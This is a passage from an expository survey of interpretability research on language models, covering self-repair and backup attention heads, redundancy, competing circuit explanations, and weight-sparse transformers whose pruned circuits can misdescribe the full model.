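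The ordinary score did not show this. A smaller circuit with no backup or negative heads came within 0.1 of the model's logit difference, closer than the 26-head circuit, which was 0.46 away. But the smaller circuit did much worse than the larger one when heads were removed from both the circuit and the model.

### Why would a head oppose the right answer?

Head 10.7, one of the negative name movers, can improve predictions on other text, even though lowering the score of the right name looks like a mistake in these sentences. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) studied the head on ordinary web text and found that when the model is about to repeat a word from the text, the head suppresses it. In "All's fair in love and", for example, earlier parts of the model predict another "love". Head 10.7 attends to the earlier "love" and lowers the score of that word, which makes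 "war" more likely.

McDougall and colleagues tested how much of the head's behaviour this explains by removing everything the head does except suppressing words the model was already predicting. That suppression alone accounted for 76.9% of the head's effect on the model's predictions. So in the sentences about Mary and John, the head apparently suppresses "Mary" because it is a copied word. The head suppresses both right and wrong copies, but this improves the model's predictions overall on ordinary text.

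This also partly explains the puzzle of the missing name movers. Once the name movers stop promoting "Mary", the negative heads have less to suppress, so they lower its score less. McDougall and colleagues attribute 39% of the compensation in this task to the two negative heads. The backup heads compensate differently, by attending more to a name when the name movers are gone than when they are copying it.

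### Measuring self-repair

Researchers call this compensation "self-repair". In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) looked for it in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model, using 1,209 factual prompts. On each prompt, they replaced one layer's output with its output on other prompts and measured how the later layers' direct effects changed. A component's direct effect is how much its output raises a word's score, not counting what later components do with that output.

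When an attention layer in the middle of the model was ablated, later layers restored about 70% of the score that the model's top-ranked word had lost. Some of this recovery came from another attention layer, which contributed more than before. The rest came from late multi-layer perceptrons, which normally lower that word's score but lowered it less after the ablation.

Wang and colleagues had suggested that self-repair comes from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network, which would favor networks with backup parts. But the Chinchilla model shows self-repair even though it was trained without dropout, so self-repair must have at least one other cause. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training itself may occasionally break components and so have a similar effect.

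In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) ablated single attention heads in several model families, using general text. They define self-repair as the change in the score of the correct next word minus the change in the ablated head's direct effect. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the score but removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

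They found self-repair in the later layers of every model family. It was usually incomplete and varied greatly from word to word, even for the same head. Sometimes it overcompensated, so the model did better without the head. They concluded that self-repair was unlikely to have a single clear explanation, and identified two causes.

Normalisation is one reason that removing a head can lower a score by less than the head contributed. The model rescales its activations to a standard size before producing scores. Removing a head often makes the activations smaller, so the model divides by a smaller number, which increases every other component's contribution. In an invented example, the right word has a score of 15, the head contributes 0.5 of it, and removing the head shrinks the divisor enough to multiply the remaining score by 1.02. The new score is 14.5 × 1.02 = 14.79, so the loss is 0.21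 instead of 0.5, although no other component has changed its output. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they treat this as a rough guide.

The other cause is *anti-erasure*. Suppose an early component adds 1 to a score and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7. Removing the early component also removes the subtraction, so the score falls by only 0.3. In Llama-7B, the strongest compensating neuron often made up for at least 10% of the ablated head's direct effect. But different neurons did this on different prompts, so it would be hard to add them to a circuit as a fixed group.

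Rushing and Nanda also suggest, more speculatively, that each layer may correct errors that remain in the model's current prediction. If a head that would have copied a name is missing, the prediction still lacks a name, and a later head can supply it. In support, they found that the backup name movers started copying names when given the same input as the name movers. But they note that some basic kinds of head don't seem to be repaired at all.

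### Does ablation cause the repair?

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) that much of what looks like repair after a removal was already happening before it. They asked four language models whether statements were true, and found one or two neurons in each model that carried just over half of the effect on the answer. They then adjusted the signal of these core neurons in steps instead of removing them.

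Suppose a core neuron has an activation of 6 on a true statement and 2 on a matching false one. On the scale Ahmad and colleagues use, an activation of 6 is a dose λ of +1, the midpoint of 4 is 0, and 2 is −1. Setting the neuron to zero is therefore a dose of −2. A researcher who did this to remove the signal would instead have reversed it and made it twice as strong.

If a later component switched on only when the core failed, its contribution would stay flat as the dose fell and then rise. Ahmad and colleagues found something closer to a straight line:

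contribution = own + γλ,

where "own" is what the component contributes at a dose of 0, and γ is how strongly it responds to the core. When γ is negative, they call the component a *counterweight*, since its support for the answer grows as the core's signal weakens. One counterweight in a Gemma model went from lowering the score of the right answer by 2.1 to raising it by 3.9. Of the 81 later components they tested, 68 had a slope that was reliably different from zero, and 52 of these were counterweights. In the indirect-object circuit, seven of the ten heads they could test followed the same rule, and all seven were counterweights.

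The evidence for one general rule is still limited. Ahmad and colleagues chose the components in the four models for output weights that favoured or suppressed words to do with truth. Most of their experiments use a single task, and the straight line holds only over a limited range of doses. They also find that normalisation explains at most 4.5% of the response, far less than Rushing and Nanda's 30%. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because Rushing and Nanda replaced a head's whole output with one from unrelated text, which is more likely to change the overall size of the activations.

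Gong and colleagues found that the eight backup heads in GPT-2 already added 0.57 to the logit difference in the intact model, and 1.68 after the name movers were removed. The increase was gradual as they removed more of the name movers. They describe the backups as dormant until the name movers fail, which seems to contradict this account, but the measurements are compatible with a counterweight, which can favour the right answer at every dose and still favour it more when the core is weak.

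Their main contribution is a way to find backups. They ablate each head with the name movers present and again with the name movers removed, then rank heads by how much more the output changes the second time. Given a known backup and another head chosen at random, this ranking puts the backup higher 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. The ranking no longer picked out the backups when they instead removed other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage, so it doesn't simply respond to any disruption.

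A researcher using the method has to specify which heads to remove first, and it has worked much less well where nobody had already identified the backups. Across four kinds of head, its rankings correlated only weakly with a separate measure of repair (about 0.12 on average).

Some circuits seem to have no compact backup. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) removed a circuit for telling living things from non-living ones in each of four models, then repeated the search on what was left. The new circuits scored close to zero. According to the paper, a backup could still exist if it was spread over many connections or if finding it required other data.

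### Four kinds of redundancy

This simplified table separates four arrangements that people might all call redundant. The intact network outputs 1 in each arrangement except the cancelling pair, whose two parts add up to 0.

| Arrangement | Intact | Without the first part | Without the second part | Without both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact duplicates | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Main part and backup | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
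| Signal, and a part that cancels it | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Ten parts that each add 0.1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 |

Exact duplicates do the same thing on every input. A short explanation can describe one of them and still be right about what the network computes. But it leaves out the number of copies, which matters to anyone who wants to disable the behaviour or predict the effect of damage.

**A backup** gives the same results in the table as a duplicate, but it contributes little or nothing in the intact network. Gong and colleagues prove that the usual measurements of each component in the intact model can fail to distinguish a completely dormant backup from an irrelevant component. An explanation that omits the backup may correctly describe how the intact network produces an answer, but it will wrongly predict that the answer disappears when the main part is removed. It will also leave out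 any inputs on which the network relies mainly on the backup.

Two components that cancel each other out can look like a component and its backup if we test only one of them. McGrath and colleagues illustrate this with two toy models. In one, a second component subtracts whatever the first adds. In the other, the second component supplies the signal only if the first fails to. Removing the first component doesn't change the output of either model, but with both components intact, the first model outputs 0 and the second outputs the full signal. Some of the surplus gates in a logic gate network also cancel each other out, and a reader can confirm by algebra that they always do. We have no such guarantee for a language model. An explanation that omits a cancelling pair because it adds up to zero on the test examples will be wrong on any input where the two parts don't cancel.

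When an output comes from **many weak contributions**, no single part accounts for much of it. A pruning method that drops every part contributing less than 0.15 will drop all ten parts in the last row of the table, and the output will be 0. GPT-2 small may work this way. Wang and colleagues could remove any one of its multi-layer perceptrons after the first without much harm, but removing all of them at once left the model unable to do the task. The many narrow arithmetic rules in Llama3-8B are another likely case. In such cases, a short list of the most important parts leaves out most of the computation. A short description of the total can replace the list, but only if the contributions follow a common pattern.

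### Can we describe redundant parts as one?

Someone might reply that redundancy is harmless to an explanation. If eight heads all copy names, we can say "these heads copy the name" and ignore how many there are, just as people usually explain a bridge without describing each strand of its cables.

Grouping neurons sometimes works very well. In the network that adds modulo 113, simple formulas can replace most of the neurons, so a reader can learn the algorithm without looking at each one. The grouping is safe because the formulas describe individual neurons and researchers can check them on every possible input.

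Grouping fails when components agree only on the inputs researchers tested. Suppose one head copies the name that appears once, and another copies whichever name comes first. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", both copy "Mary". If the sentence starts with "When John and Mary", the first head still copies "Mary", but the second copies "John". A researcher who tested only sentences of the first kind would find that either head could replace the other, and could call both name movers.

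The real backups differ in similar ways. Wang and colleagues found that only four of the eight closely resemble the name movers. Two attend equally to both names and copy them, one prefers the first mention of "John", and one seems to copy the subjects of clauses. Wang and colleagues think that training is unlikely to produce perfectly redundant parts and that researchers are more likely to see redundancy when they study one narrow task.

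The label "backup" may fit these heads only in this task, since Rushing and Nanda saw some of them moving names in more general text even when nothing was ablated. *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* (2024) used the weights of GPT-2's heads to work out which relations between words they implement. It confirmed that the three name movers copy names and that the two negative heads suppress them, but found that each of the five also implements many other relations.

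A group can therefore be sound for one purpose and misleading for another. Researchers can check a group by leaving one member in place, ablating the rest, and repeating this for each member on a wide range of inputs. If the members are interchangeable, the results should match. Testing only the whole group can hide differences between members, because one may compensate for another.

A good score for the group as a whole isn't enough either. Gong and colleagues tried two ways of adding eight heads to a circuit that lacked its backups. Before the additions, the circuit's response to losing the name movers differed from the full model's by 0.47. Adding the heads with the largest effects after the removal reduced this gap to 0.18, while adding the heads whose effects had grown most reduced it to 0.24. But removing the first group along with the name movers disturbed the model's predictions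 on unrelated text more than three times as much as removing the second group with them. The group that scored better on the indirect-object task included heads that the model also needed for other things.

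## Can several different explanations fit the same network?

Two researchers can study the same network and find different circuits that both pass the usual tests, because pruning may keep either of two redundant components. They might also agree on the circuit but disagree about what its parts compute.

Statisticians call a model identifiable if the data can determine its parameters uniquely. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) extends the term to explanations of neural networks, calling an explanation identifiable if it is the only one that meets the stated tests.

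Two explanations can differ without conflicting. For example, one may describe what a circuit computes and the other how it does so. Méloux and colleagues call explanations incompatible only if they describe the same behaviour in the same kind of terms but give different algorithms, or locate the same algorithm in different neurons.

### Every circuit in an XOR network

Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR. The network is small enough for a computer to try every possible circuit. They searched for explanations in two ways.

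One search starts with circuits and then looks for their meaning:

1. Remove some combination of neurons and connections, and run what remains as a separate network. If it always gives the right answer, keep it as a perfect circuit. Repeat this for every combination.
2. Go through each perfect circuit layer by layer. For each neuron, list the activations it produces, and find every way to divide them into a low group that stands for 0 and a high group that stands for 1. Each division makes the neuron a logic gate.
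3. If several gates fit a neuron, continue with each of them separately. If none fits, abandon that reading.

This search found 85 perfect circuits, with an average of 535.8 consistent gate readings each, or 45,543 in total. The count excludes readings that only swap the labels 0 and 1 and readings that spread a gate over several neurons.

The other search starts with an algorithm and looks for neurons that match its steps. For example, XOR equals (a OR b) AND (a NAND b), so the search looks for some neurons that hold "a OR b" and others that hold "a NAND b". Méloux and colleagues tried two such algorithms and found 159 perfect placements, including some for each algorithm. That number seems unusually high, since in their later experiments, networks trained on a single gate had about 10 on average.

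### Interchange interventions

A placement might assign "a NAND b" to a certain neuron. To test a placement, Méloux and colleagues used interchange interventions, which copy an intermediate result from one run of the network into another.

1. Run the network on a source input, such as 0, 0, and record the neuron's activation.
2. Run the network on a base input, such as 1, 1, but replace the neuron's activation with the recorded one.
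3. Make the same replacement in the algorithm and compare the two outputs.

In the algorithm, "a OR b" is 1 for the base input, and the transplanted "a NAND b" is also 1, so the output should be 1. This is a strict test, because the correct output for both 0, 0 and 1, 1 is 0. The four possible inputs give 16 pairs of base and source. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of these pairs on which the network and the algorithm agree, and a perfect placement scores 1 for every intermediate step.

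Ablation shows only that a component matters. An interchange intervention also tests a claim about what the component represents, yet all 159 placements passed.

### Two readings of one circuit

Méloux and colleagues took one circuit from another XOR network of the same size and listed all 24 ways to read it as logic gates. The table compares two of these readings. K1 and K2 are the circuit's two neurons in the second hidden layer.

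| a | b | a XOR b | K1 if K1 gives the answer | K2 if K1 gives the answer | K1 if K2 gives the answer | K2 if K2 gives the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

In one reading, K1 means "the inputs are the same", and the output neuron negates K1 and ignores K2. In the other, K2 means "the inputs differ", and the output neuron copies K2 and ignores K1. Both readings are easy to follow and give the correct output for all four rows, but they differ on which neuron matters.

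Both explanations can fit because each neuron has three levels of activation instead of two. K1 is lowest when the inputs differ, higher for (0, 0) and highest for (1, 1). A cutoff at 0.151 groups (0, 0) with (1, 1), while a cutoff at 0.397 groups it with the inputs that differ. K2 has the same ambiguity in reverse. The output neuron can use the exact activations of K1 and K2, so the network doesn't need a cutoff.

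An interchange intervention could distinguish these readings. If we run the circuit on the input 0, 1 but replace K2's activation with the one it has on 1, 1, the output should stay at 1 if only K1 matters and change to 0 if only K2 matters. The test for gate readings doesn't include this intervention, because it uses only the activations that occur in normal runs.

The 24 readings are also less different than their number suggests. Across the four inputs, they give the neurons only six different sets of values. The other differences concern combinations of values that never reach a gate, as in the logic gate networks. For example, "not K1" and "K2 but not K1" give the same output unless K1 and K2 are both 0, which never happens in the reading where K1 gives the answer. Many of the 45,543 readings of the original network may differ only in this way, although an intervention could still produce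 the missing combinations.

### Larger networks and more tasks

The number of explanations grows quickly with the size of the network. As Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of gate readings per network rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect placements rose from 8 to 3,700. The true reading counts are higher, because this experiment searched only circuits that left out more than 30% of the network. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect placement, and none had exactly one gate reading.

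Training on several tasks reduced the number of explanations instead. When a network with three neurons in each hidden layer had to compute several gates from the same two inputs, the number of explanations fell as the number of gates rose to four, then stopped changing significantly. Méloux and colleagues had expected this, because a network with more to do should use its neurons more efficiently. Language models are far larger than these networks, which should increase the number of explanations, but they also learn far more tasks, which should reduce it. The experiments don't show which effect is stronger.

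Training doesn't seem to cause the ambiguity. Some untrained networks that happened to compute a gate also had several explanations. A larger network that tells handwritten zeros from ones had 3,209 perfect circuits in its last few layers alone.

### Matrices or cosets?

In practice, research teams have also disagreed about networks trained on group operations. A group is a set in which combining any two elements gives another element of the set, and every element has an inverse that undoes it. Numbers under modular addition form a group, and so do the 120 ways of shuffling five objects, where combining two shuffles means doing one after the other.

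Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, argue that networks learn to combine elements by multiplying matrices:

1. Convert the elements a and b into matrices ρ(a) and ρ(b).
2. Multiply them to get ρ(ab), the matrix of the right answer.
3. Give each possible answer c the score tr(ρ(ab)ρ(c⁻¹)), where c⁻¹ is the inverse of c and tr, the trace, is the sum of the numbers on a matrix's diagonal. The right answer gets the highest score.

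For modular addition, the matrices are rotations, and the method becomes the clock algorithm. For shuffles, the simplest matrix is five-by-five, with a 1 in row i and column j if object j moves to position i, and 0 elsewhere. The score is then the number of objects that ab and c move to the same place. The right answer scores 5, and an answer that differs from it by one swap scores 3.

The network that Chughtai and colleagues studied most closely used a four-by-four version of this grid, which lowers every score by 1. It also used a single number that is +1 for shuffles made from an even number of swaps and −1 for the rest. These two kinds of score explained 84.8% of the variation in the network's outputs. When the researchers kept only that part of the outputs, the error on new pairs fell by 70%. They also report recovering the product matrices from the neurons' activations.

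Stander and colleagues (2023) instead explained such networks with cosets, which are equal-sized sets that divide up a group. For example, we can sort the 120 shuffles into five sets of 24 according to where they move object 5. If b moves object 5 to position 2, and a moves whatever is in position 2 to position 4, the answer must be in the set of shuffles that move object 5 to position 4. Doing the same for the other objects leaves only one possible shuffle.

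Multiplying matrices and eliminating candidates can give the same scores, even though they sound like different algorithms. Each entry in the grid records whether a shuffle belongs to one of these cosets. If a candidate gets one point for every coset it shares with the right answer, its total is the number of objects that both shuffles send to the same place, which is exactly the matrix score. In this simple version, we can't tell the two accounts apart from the outputs or from the presence of the grid in the network's input weights, but we could from how the neurons get from a and b to ab.

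Wu and colleagues (2024) tried to settle the dispute by using a network's weights to prove lower bounds on its accuracy. An explanation that leads to a much higher bound than another for the same effort probably captures more of what the network does. But a high bound can't rule out other explanations that would do as well.

Knowing which solutions training can reach might also narrow the choice of explanations. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) takes this approach in a simplified setting, where the network is trained on every pair of group elements and learns the directions of its weights before their scale, whereas training normally adjusts both together.

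Researchers who use the same method may still find different circuits in separately trained networks. Chughtai and colleagues found that training runs differed in which matrices the network used and how many kinds. They see this as evidence for a weak form of universality, in which networks share general principles but not particular circuits.

### Many circuits for copying

Researchers can repeat a circuit search and compare the results, though nobody can list every circuit in a language model. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) did this with a copying task, where the model should predict D after a sequence such as A B C D … A B C. They tested five conditions: four used words from different frequency bands, from fairly rare to very common, and the fifth mixed all four bands. They ran three searches per condition in each of five open language models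 from the Pythia family, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, which gave 75 circuits.

Overlap is the number of connections that two circuits share, divided by the number that appear in either. In the largest model, the average overlap was 0.385 for two searches on the same band and 0.366 for searches on different bands. The search is therefore so unstable that most of the difference between circuits appears even when the type of word stays the same. But the band made a small, statistically reliable difference in every model. A researcher who found only one circuit per band might conclude that the model copies rare and common words in different ways.

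To check this, Bayat Makou and colleagues took the core of connections shared by all five conditions and added the connections found in only one. In the largest model, this raised accuracy by about 76 percentage points on the condition those connections came from and by 73 on the others, so connections that looked specialised were almost as useful in the other conditions. In the four larger models, the connections found in at least three conditions closed at least 99% of the gap between the core and the full circuit.

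They also transplanted the model's internal state at the last position from a sequence in one band to a sequence in another. In the four larger models, the output matched the transplanted state at least 94% of the time, and it made almost no difference whether the two sequences came from the same band.

These tests can detect a clear difference between mechanisms, although a pretrained model might contain subtler differences. The researchers checked this by training small networks to follow two rules. After one cue, the network had to copy a word from the prompt, and after another, it had to answer from a memorised table. In six networks, separate ablations confirmed that the two rules relied on different components. Circuits for different rules overlapped by 0.21, compared with 0.79 for repeated searches on the same rule, and the connections specific to one rule didn't help with the other.

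The evidence for a single copying mechanism is strong, but the circuits aren't fully interchangeable. In the largest model, circuits found on rarer words scored 92.1% on more common ones, while circuits found on more common words scored only 71.7% on rarer ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this gap to circuit size, because the circuits for rarer words keep more connections. So a circuit found on common words can leave out connections that the model needs for rare ones, even if the model copies both in the same way.

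The method also treats each connection between components as a unit, so the circuits for two bands would look the same even if the bands used a connection to carry different features or used it at different positions in the text. In a smaller replication on subject–verb agreement, connections again worked well across bands, but the circuits for rarer words were not consistently larger.

Different circuits sometimes implement different mechanisms. Rai and colleagues found a few pairs of task variants in which neither variant's circuit worked on the other. Testing each circuit on the other's inputs distinguished these cases from the copying circuits, which comparing the connections alone wouldn't have done.

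### When any algorithm fits any network

The result of an interchange intervention depends on how researchers look for a step in the activations. Méloux and colleagues looked for steps in groups of neurons. Researchers who study language models often use linear maps to look for steps in weighted combinations of neurons. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that if the map can be any reversible function, however complicated, then under five assumptions any algorithm for a task fits any network that solves it.

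A flexible map from activations to variables can mislead. Suppose a neuron holds 2a + b, where a and b are bits, so its activation is 0, 1, 2 or 3. With a single threshold, we can find "a OR b" between 0 and 1, a itself between 1 and 2, and "a AND b" between 2 and 3. We can't find "a XOR b", because 1 and 2 would have to be on one side and 0 and 3 on the other. But a lookup table can assign 0 or 1 to each activation separately, so it can find XOR and every other function of the two bits. The table would then be doing the computation that we attribute to the network.

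The proof works in a similar way. It assumes that each layer preserves enough information to identify the input and that, for every possible output, each layer has a state that leads to it. A sufficiently complicated map can then recover the input, compute what the algorithm would do and select a state that produces the matching output. The proof also assumes that the possible inputs can be listed one by one, and that the network solves the task and has enough neurons in the right order to hold the algorithm's steps.

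Sutter and colleagues tested this on sentences like those about Mary and John. Their algorithm has one intermediate step, which records whether the person giving something was named first or second. With a flexible map, the algorithm fitted Pythia models perfectly even when the models had random weights and couldn't do the task. With a linear map, the fit was close to perfect only in a fully trained model.

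In practice, the flexible map failed when the test sentences used names that were not in its training data. In a different task, the researchers tried an algorithm that copies the first input and then computes the answer directly. It passed only about half of the interventions with every kind of map they tried, probably because their flexible map was still too simple.

Linear maps avoid the problem the theorem describes, but a network may not store every step linearly. Sutter and colleagues suggest using linear maps when there is reason to think the features are linear. Otherwise, researchers must weigh a map's accuracy against its complexity, and there is no agreed way to do so.

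### Does an explanation have to be unique?

One reply to these results is that several explanations may be acceptable if they all help us predict and control the network. Méloux and colleagues compare this to classical mechanics, whose Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions use different quantities but make identical predictions. The matrix and coset accounts may be similarly related, at least in their scores.

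The analogy doesn't fit every case, because the two versions of mechanics agree in every situation, while the two readings of the XOR circuit agree only if nobody changes K1 or K2. Someone trying to change the circuit's answer would intervene on different neurons depending on which reading they believed, and the intervention might have no effect.

Stricter tests could eliminate some explanations. The XOR network with 59 perfect circuits had 114,230 gate readings, but only 12 placements of four algorithms passed every interchange intervention. The two searches considered different candidates, so the test doesn't explain the whole drop. Choosing the simplest explanation may not be enough. Méloux and colleagues see little reason to reject a different algorithm only because it uses one more neuron. They suggest requiring an explanation to cover every state of the network, with a justification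 for anything left out. They also recommend combining several kinds of test. Sutter and colleagues' theorem implies that any such test must restrict the map from activations to steps, and their experiment suggests trying the map on new examples.

Tiny networks may also be a poor guide to larger ones. XOR has only four inputs, so researchers have few chances to catch a wrong explanation, while they can test a language model on endless prompts. Méloux and colleagues accept that larger models may behave differently, but say that someone would have to show why the problem disappears. The Pythia results suggest that it persists in part. Searches still returned many different circuits at 1.4 billion parameters, but on the copying task the differences between circuits had little to do with how the model works.

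### Disagreements that affect new inputs

Researchers can disagree about how a network works and still predict the same outputs on new text. For example, two researchers might agree that a model copies the word that followed an earlier match, but credit different interchangeable connections. As with exact duplicates, the difference matters only if someone intervenes on the model.

It is also harmless for explanations to disagree about combinations of values that never occur. But in a language model, as in a gate network for photographs, a new input might produce a combination that never came up in the tests.

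The greater danger is that two explanations describe different rules that give the same answer on every test. Suppose we tested one of the networks trained to copy or use a memorised table, and every word pair in the prompts also appeared in the table. Copying and looking up the answer would then predict the same word every time. If a prompt paired a word differently from the table, copying would give the word from the prompt, while looking it up would give the word from training. We could probably identify the network's rule from a few prompts with these new pairs, but more prompts with the old pairs wouldn't help.

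## Can a circuit be easy to read and still misdescribe the model?

A circuit can match a model on every tested input and still follow a different rule. Pruning makes this more likely, because it searches a huge number of possible circuits for a small one that gives the right answers. Researchers at OpenAI tried to make the search easier by training models whose parts have few connections. They found some very simple circuits, but a later replication showed that the same kind of pruning can also produce simple circuits that the model doesn't use.

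### Training with almost every weight at zero

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on Python code. After each training step, they set most of the weights to zero, keeping only the largest in each matrix. They gradually reduced the number they kept, and in the sparsest models only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

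At each position in the text, a transformer keeps a list of numbers called the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. A neuron in an ordinary (dense) model reads from every entry, or channel, in the list, while one in a weight-sparse model reads from only a few, so training a sparse model can't easily spread one concept over many neurons and channels.

Gao and colleagues wrote 20 small coding tasks, each with two possible continuations, and found a circuit for each task as follows:

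1. Give every node an adjustable number. A node is a neuron, an attention channel, or a place where a layer reads from or writes to a residual channel. If the number is positive, keep the node. Otherwise, freeze its activation at its average over the training text.
2. Adjust the numbers by gradient descent to reduce both the error on the task and the number of nodes.
3. Take the smallest circuit that reaches a loss of 0.15. The loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability of the right answer, so a circuit that always gave the right answer a probability of 0.86 would just pass.

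### Closing a string

In one task, the model must close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. Gao and colleagues' circuit for this task has 12 nodes and 9 connections.

Two neurons in the first layer respond to opening quotation marks. The *quote detector* is positive on both kinds of mark, while the *quote type classifier* is positive on a double mark and negative on a single one. An attention head in a later layer compares a "query" from the current position with a "key" from each earlier position, and copies a "value" mainly from the positions whose keys best match the query. The detector supplies the key and the classifier supplies the value.

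With invented numbers, the text print('hello might give:

| Token | Key (is it a quotation mark?) | Value (which kind?) |
|---|---|---|
| print | 0 | 0 |
| (' | 1 | −1 |
| hello | 0 | 0 |

The query is always positive, so the head attends mostly to the opening mark and copies the −1, which raises the score of a single closing mark. Once we name the two neurons, we can explain the whole circuit in one sentence: it finds the opening mark and copies its type.

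Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. One head gives each opening bracket a positive value and averages over all the text so far. A later head classifies the list as nested if the average is high. This works on typical examples, but the average also depends on the length of the text. Suppose each opening bracket counts as 1, every other token counts as 0, and the threshold is 0.15. Two opening brackets in 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, so the model closes both, but two in 20 tokens give 0.1, so it closes only one.

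Gao and colleagues predicted from the circuit that long nested lists would cause this mistake, and the unpruned model made it. They also got the model to close a flat list with two brackets by putting unmatched opening brackets in a comment before the list. These are strong results because the circuit predicted the unpruned model's errors on inputs that the researchers hadn't used to find the circuit. Dense models of similar ability also made errors on the long lists.

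### Smaller circuits at a high price

For the same loss on a task, circuits from a weight-sparse model were about one-sixteenth the size of circuits from a dense model that predicted general text equally well. Gao and colleagues also removed each circuit while leaving the rest of the model in place, and the model then did much worse on the task.

The reverse test, removing the circuit, doesn't always give such a clear result. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) describes 16 circuits of 20 neurons each, found on short story prompts. On average, the circuits alone gave the expected word about the same probability as the full model. Removing a circuit typically cut that probability to about 12% of its original value, but for some prompts much of it remained, presumably because other pathways supported the same word.

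Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of similar ability. This is partly because AI chips are fastest when they multiply solid blocks of numbers, which scattered non-zero weights break up. Gao and colleagues think these models are unlikely ever to match the most capable dense ones. They hope instead to build interpretable models up to about the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, and to look for similar circuits in larger dense models. So far, they have struggled to go beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights without losing interpretability.

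The researchers studied only three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and each took about one person-day of work. In harder tasks, some concepts were still spread over several nodes that also did other things. The researchers warn that complex behaviour in a more capable model would produce enormous circuits and might not have a simple description.

The researchers are also cautious about whether their circuits faithfully describe the model. Freezing a node at its average shows that the circuit can work without the node's variations. A stricter test gives each supposedly irrelevant node the values it takes on other text, and their circuits were much less able to pass it. Nodes that supposedly represent the same thing should also be interchangeable, but often they weren't.

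### Drori's nonsense task

In February 2026, Jacob Drori reported a replication that tested faithfulness more directly. Drori trained weight-sparse models on simple English stories and pruned them on three tasks: choosing "he" or "she" to match a name, choosing "him" or "her" in sentences with two people, and choosing between a full stop and a question mark. The main result mostly held up. Sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense model on both pronoun tasks, but only some of them did on the punctuation task. The circuits also looked interpretable.

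Drori then gave the pruning method a task that made no sense. The correct continuation was "is" after a phrase such as "when Leo ran," and "when" after the same phrase with a female name. Ordinary text doesn't follow this rule, so training would not have taught it to the model. Yet pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that gave the nonsense answer more than 95% probability. The real pronoun task needed about 10 nodes to reach a similar loss.

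The nonsense circuit was three times larger, which is somewhat reassuring. But 30 nodes is still few, and someone who saw only this circuit and its score might conclude that the model had learned the rule. The model probably distinguishes male from female names, since it needs to for pronouns. Pruning can then keep nodes that carry this distinction and happen to favour "is" or "when", and remove whatever normally outweighs them. Drori points to earlier studies in which a similar search, applied to networks with random weights, found parts that could classify images. Those networks had not been trained, so this ability must have come from the search.

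### Missing attention and changed roles

Some circuits for sensible tasks were also misleading. In the original model, one attention head attended strongly to the name when the model chose between "he" and "she". The pruned circuit kept the head but none of its queries or keys, so the head attended equally to every word. The circuit still worked because the head's values were large on names and close to zero elsewhere. A reader of the circuit would think that the head averages over the sentence, when in the full model it picks out the name.

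Drori also found nodes that meant something different after pruning. One was positive on male names in the original model but negative on female names in the circuit. This change may be fairly harmless. Suppose the node receives −1 for a female name and +1 for any name, so its total is 1 for male names and 0 for female names. If pruning removes the +1 input, the totals become 0 and −1, but the difference between them is the same, and later parts of the circuit can still use it.

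More seriously, pruning can change what a node responds to. In a pruned circuit for sentences with two people, one node's activation at the end of the sentence indicated the first person's gender. In the original model, that activation didn't depend on the first person at all. Another node detected questions in the circuit but not in the original model. A label that accurately describes either node in the circuit would therefore misdescribe it in the original model.

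### The circuit that learned the wrong rule

The sentences with two people had the form "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", and the next word had to match the gender of the person named first, here "him". Drori pruned only on sentences in which the two people had different genders, so a circuit could succeed by matching the first person's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second person's.

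| First person | Second person | Right answer | Match the first | Opposite of the second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leo | Mia | him | him | him |
| Mia | Leo | her | her | her |
| Leo | Peter | him | him | her |
| Mia | Rita | her | her | him |

The rules agree in the first two rows and disagree in the last two. Drori ran pruning 100 times on the same model to see which rule it would find, changing only the random starting point and the order of the examples. In 77 runs, the circuit met the cut-off of 0.15. Many of these circuits gave the right answer a probability near 0 when both people had the same gender, as we would expect from the second rule.

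The full model gave the right answer a mean probability of 0.89 when the genders differed and 0.81 when they were the same. The second rule is always wrong when the genders are the same, so the model can't have relied mainly on it. Some parts of the model may follow that rule, since it did slightly worse on same-gender sentences. If so, pruning kept the minor mechanism and removed the main one.

Adding same-gender sentences to the pruning examples would rule out this mistake. But a researcher has to think of the wrong rule before knowing which examples to add, and may not think of it in a task more complex than matching a pronoun. The runs also show that one successful circuit is weak evidence, because another random start could have given a circuit that behaves the opposite way on new sentences.

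### How rescaling can help a circuit cheat

Part of the problem may come from layer normalisation, which divides activations by their overall size. When researchers remove a single head, this rescaling makes up for some of the loss. Its effect can be much larger when pruning removes almost everything.

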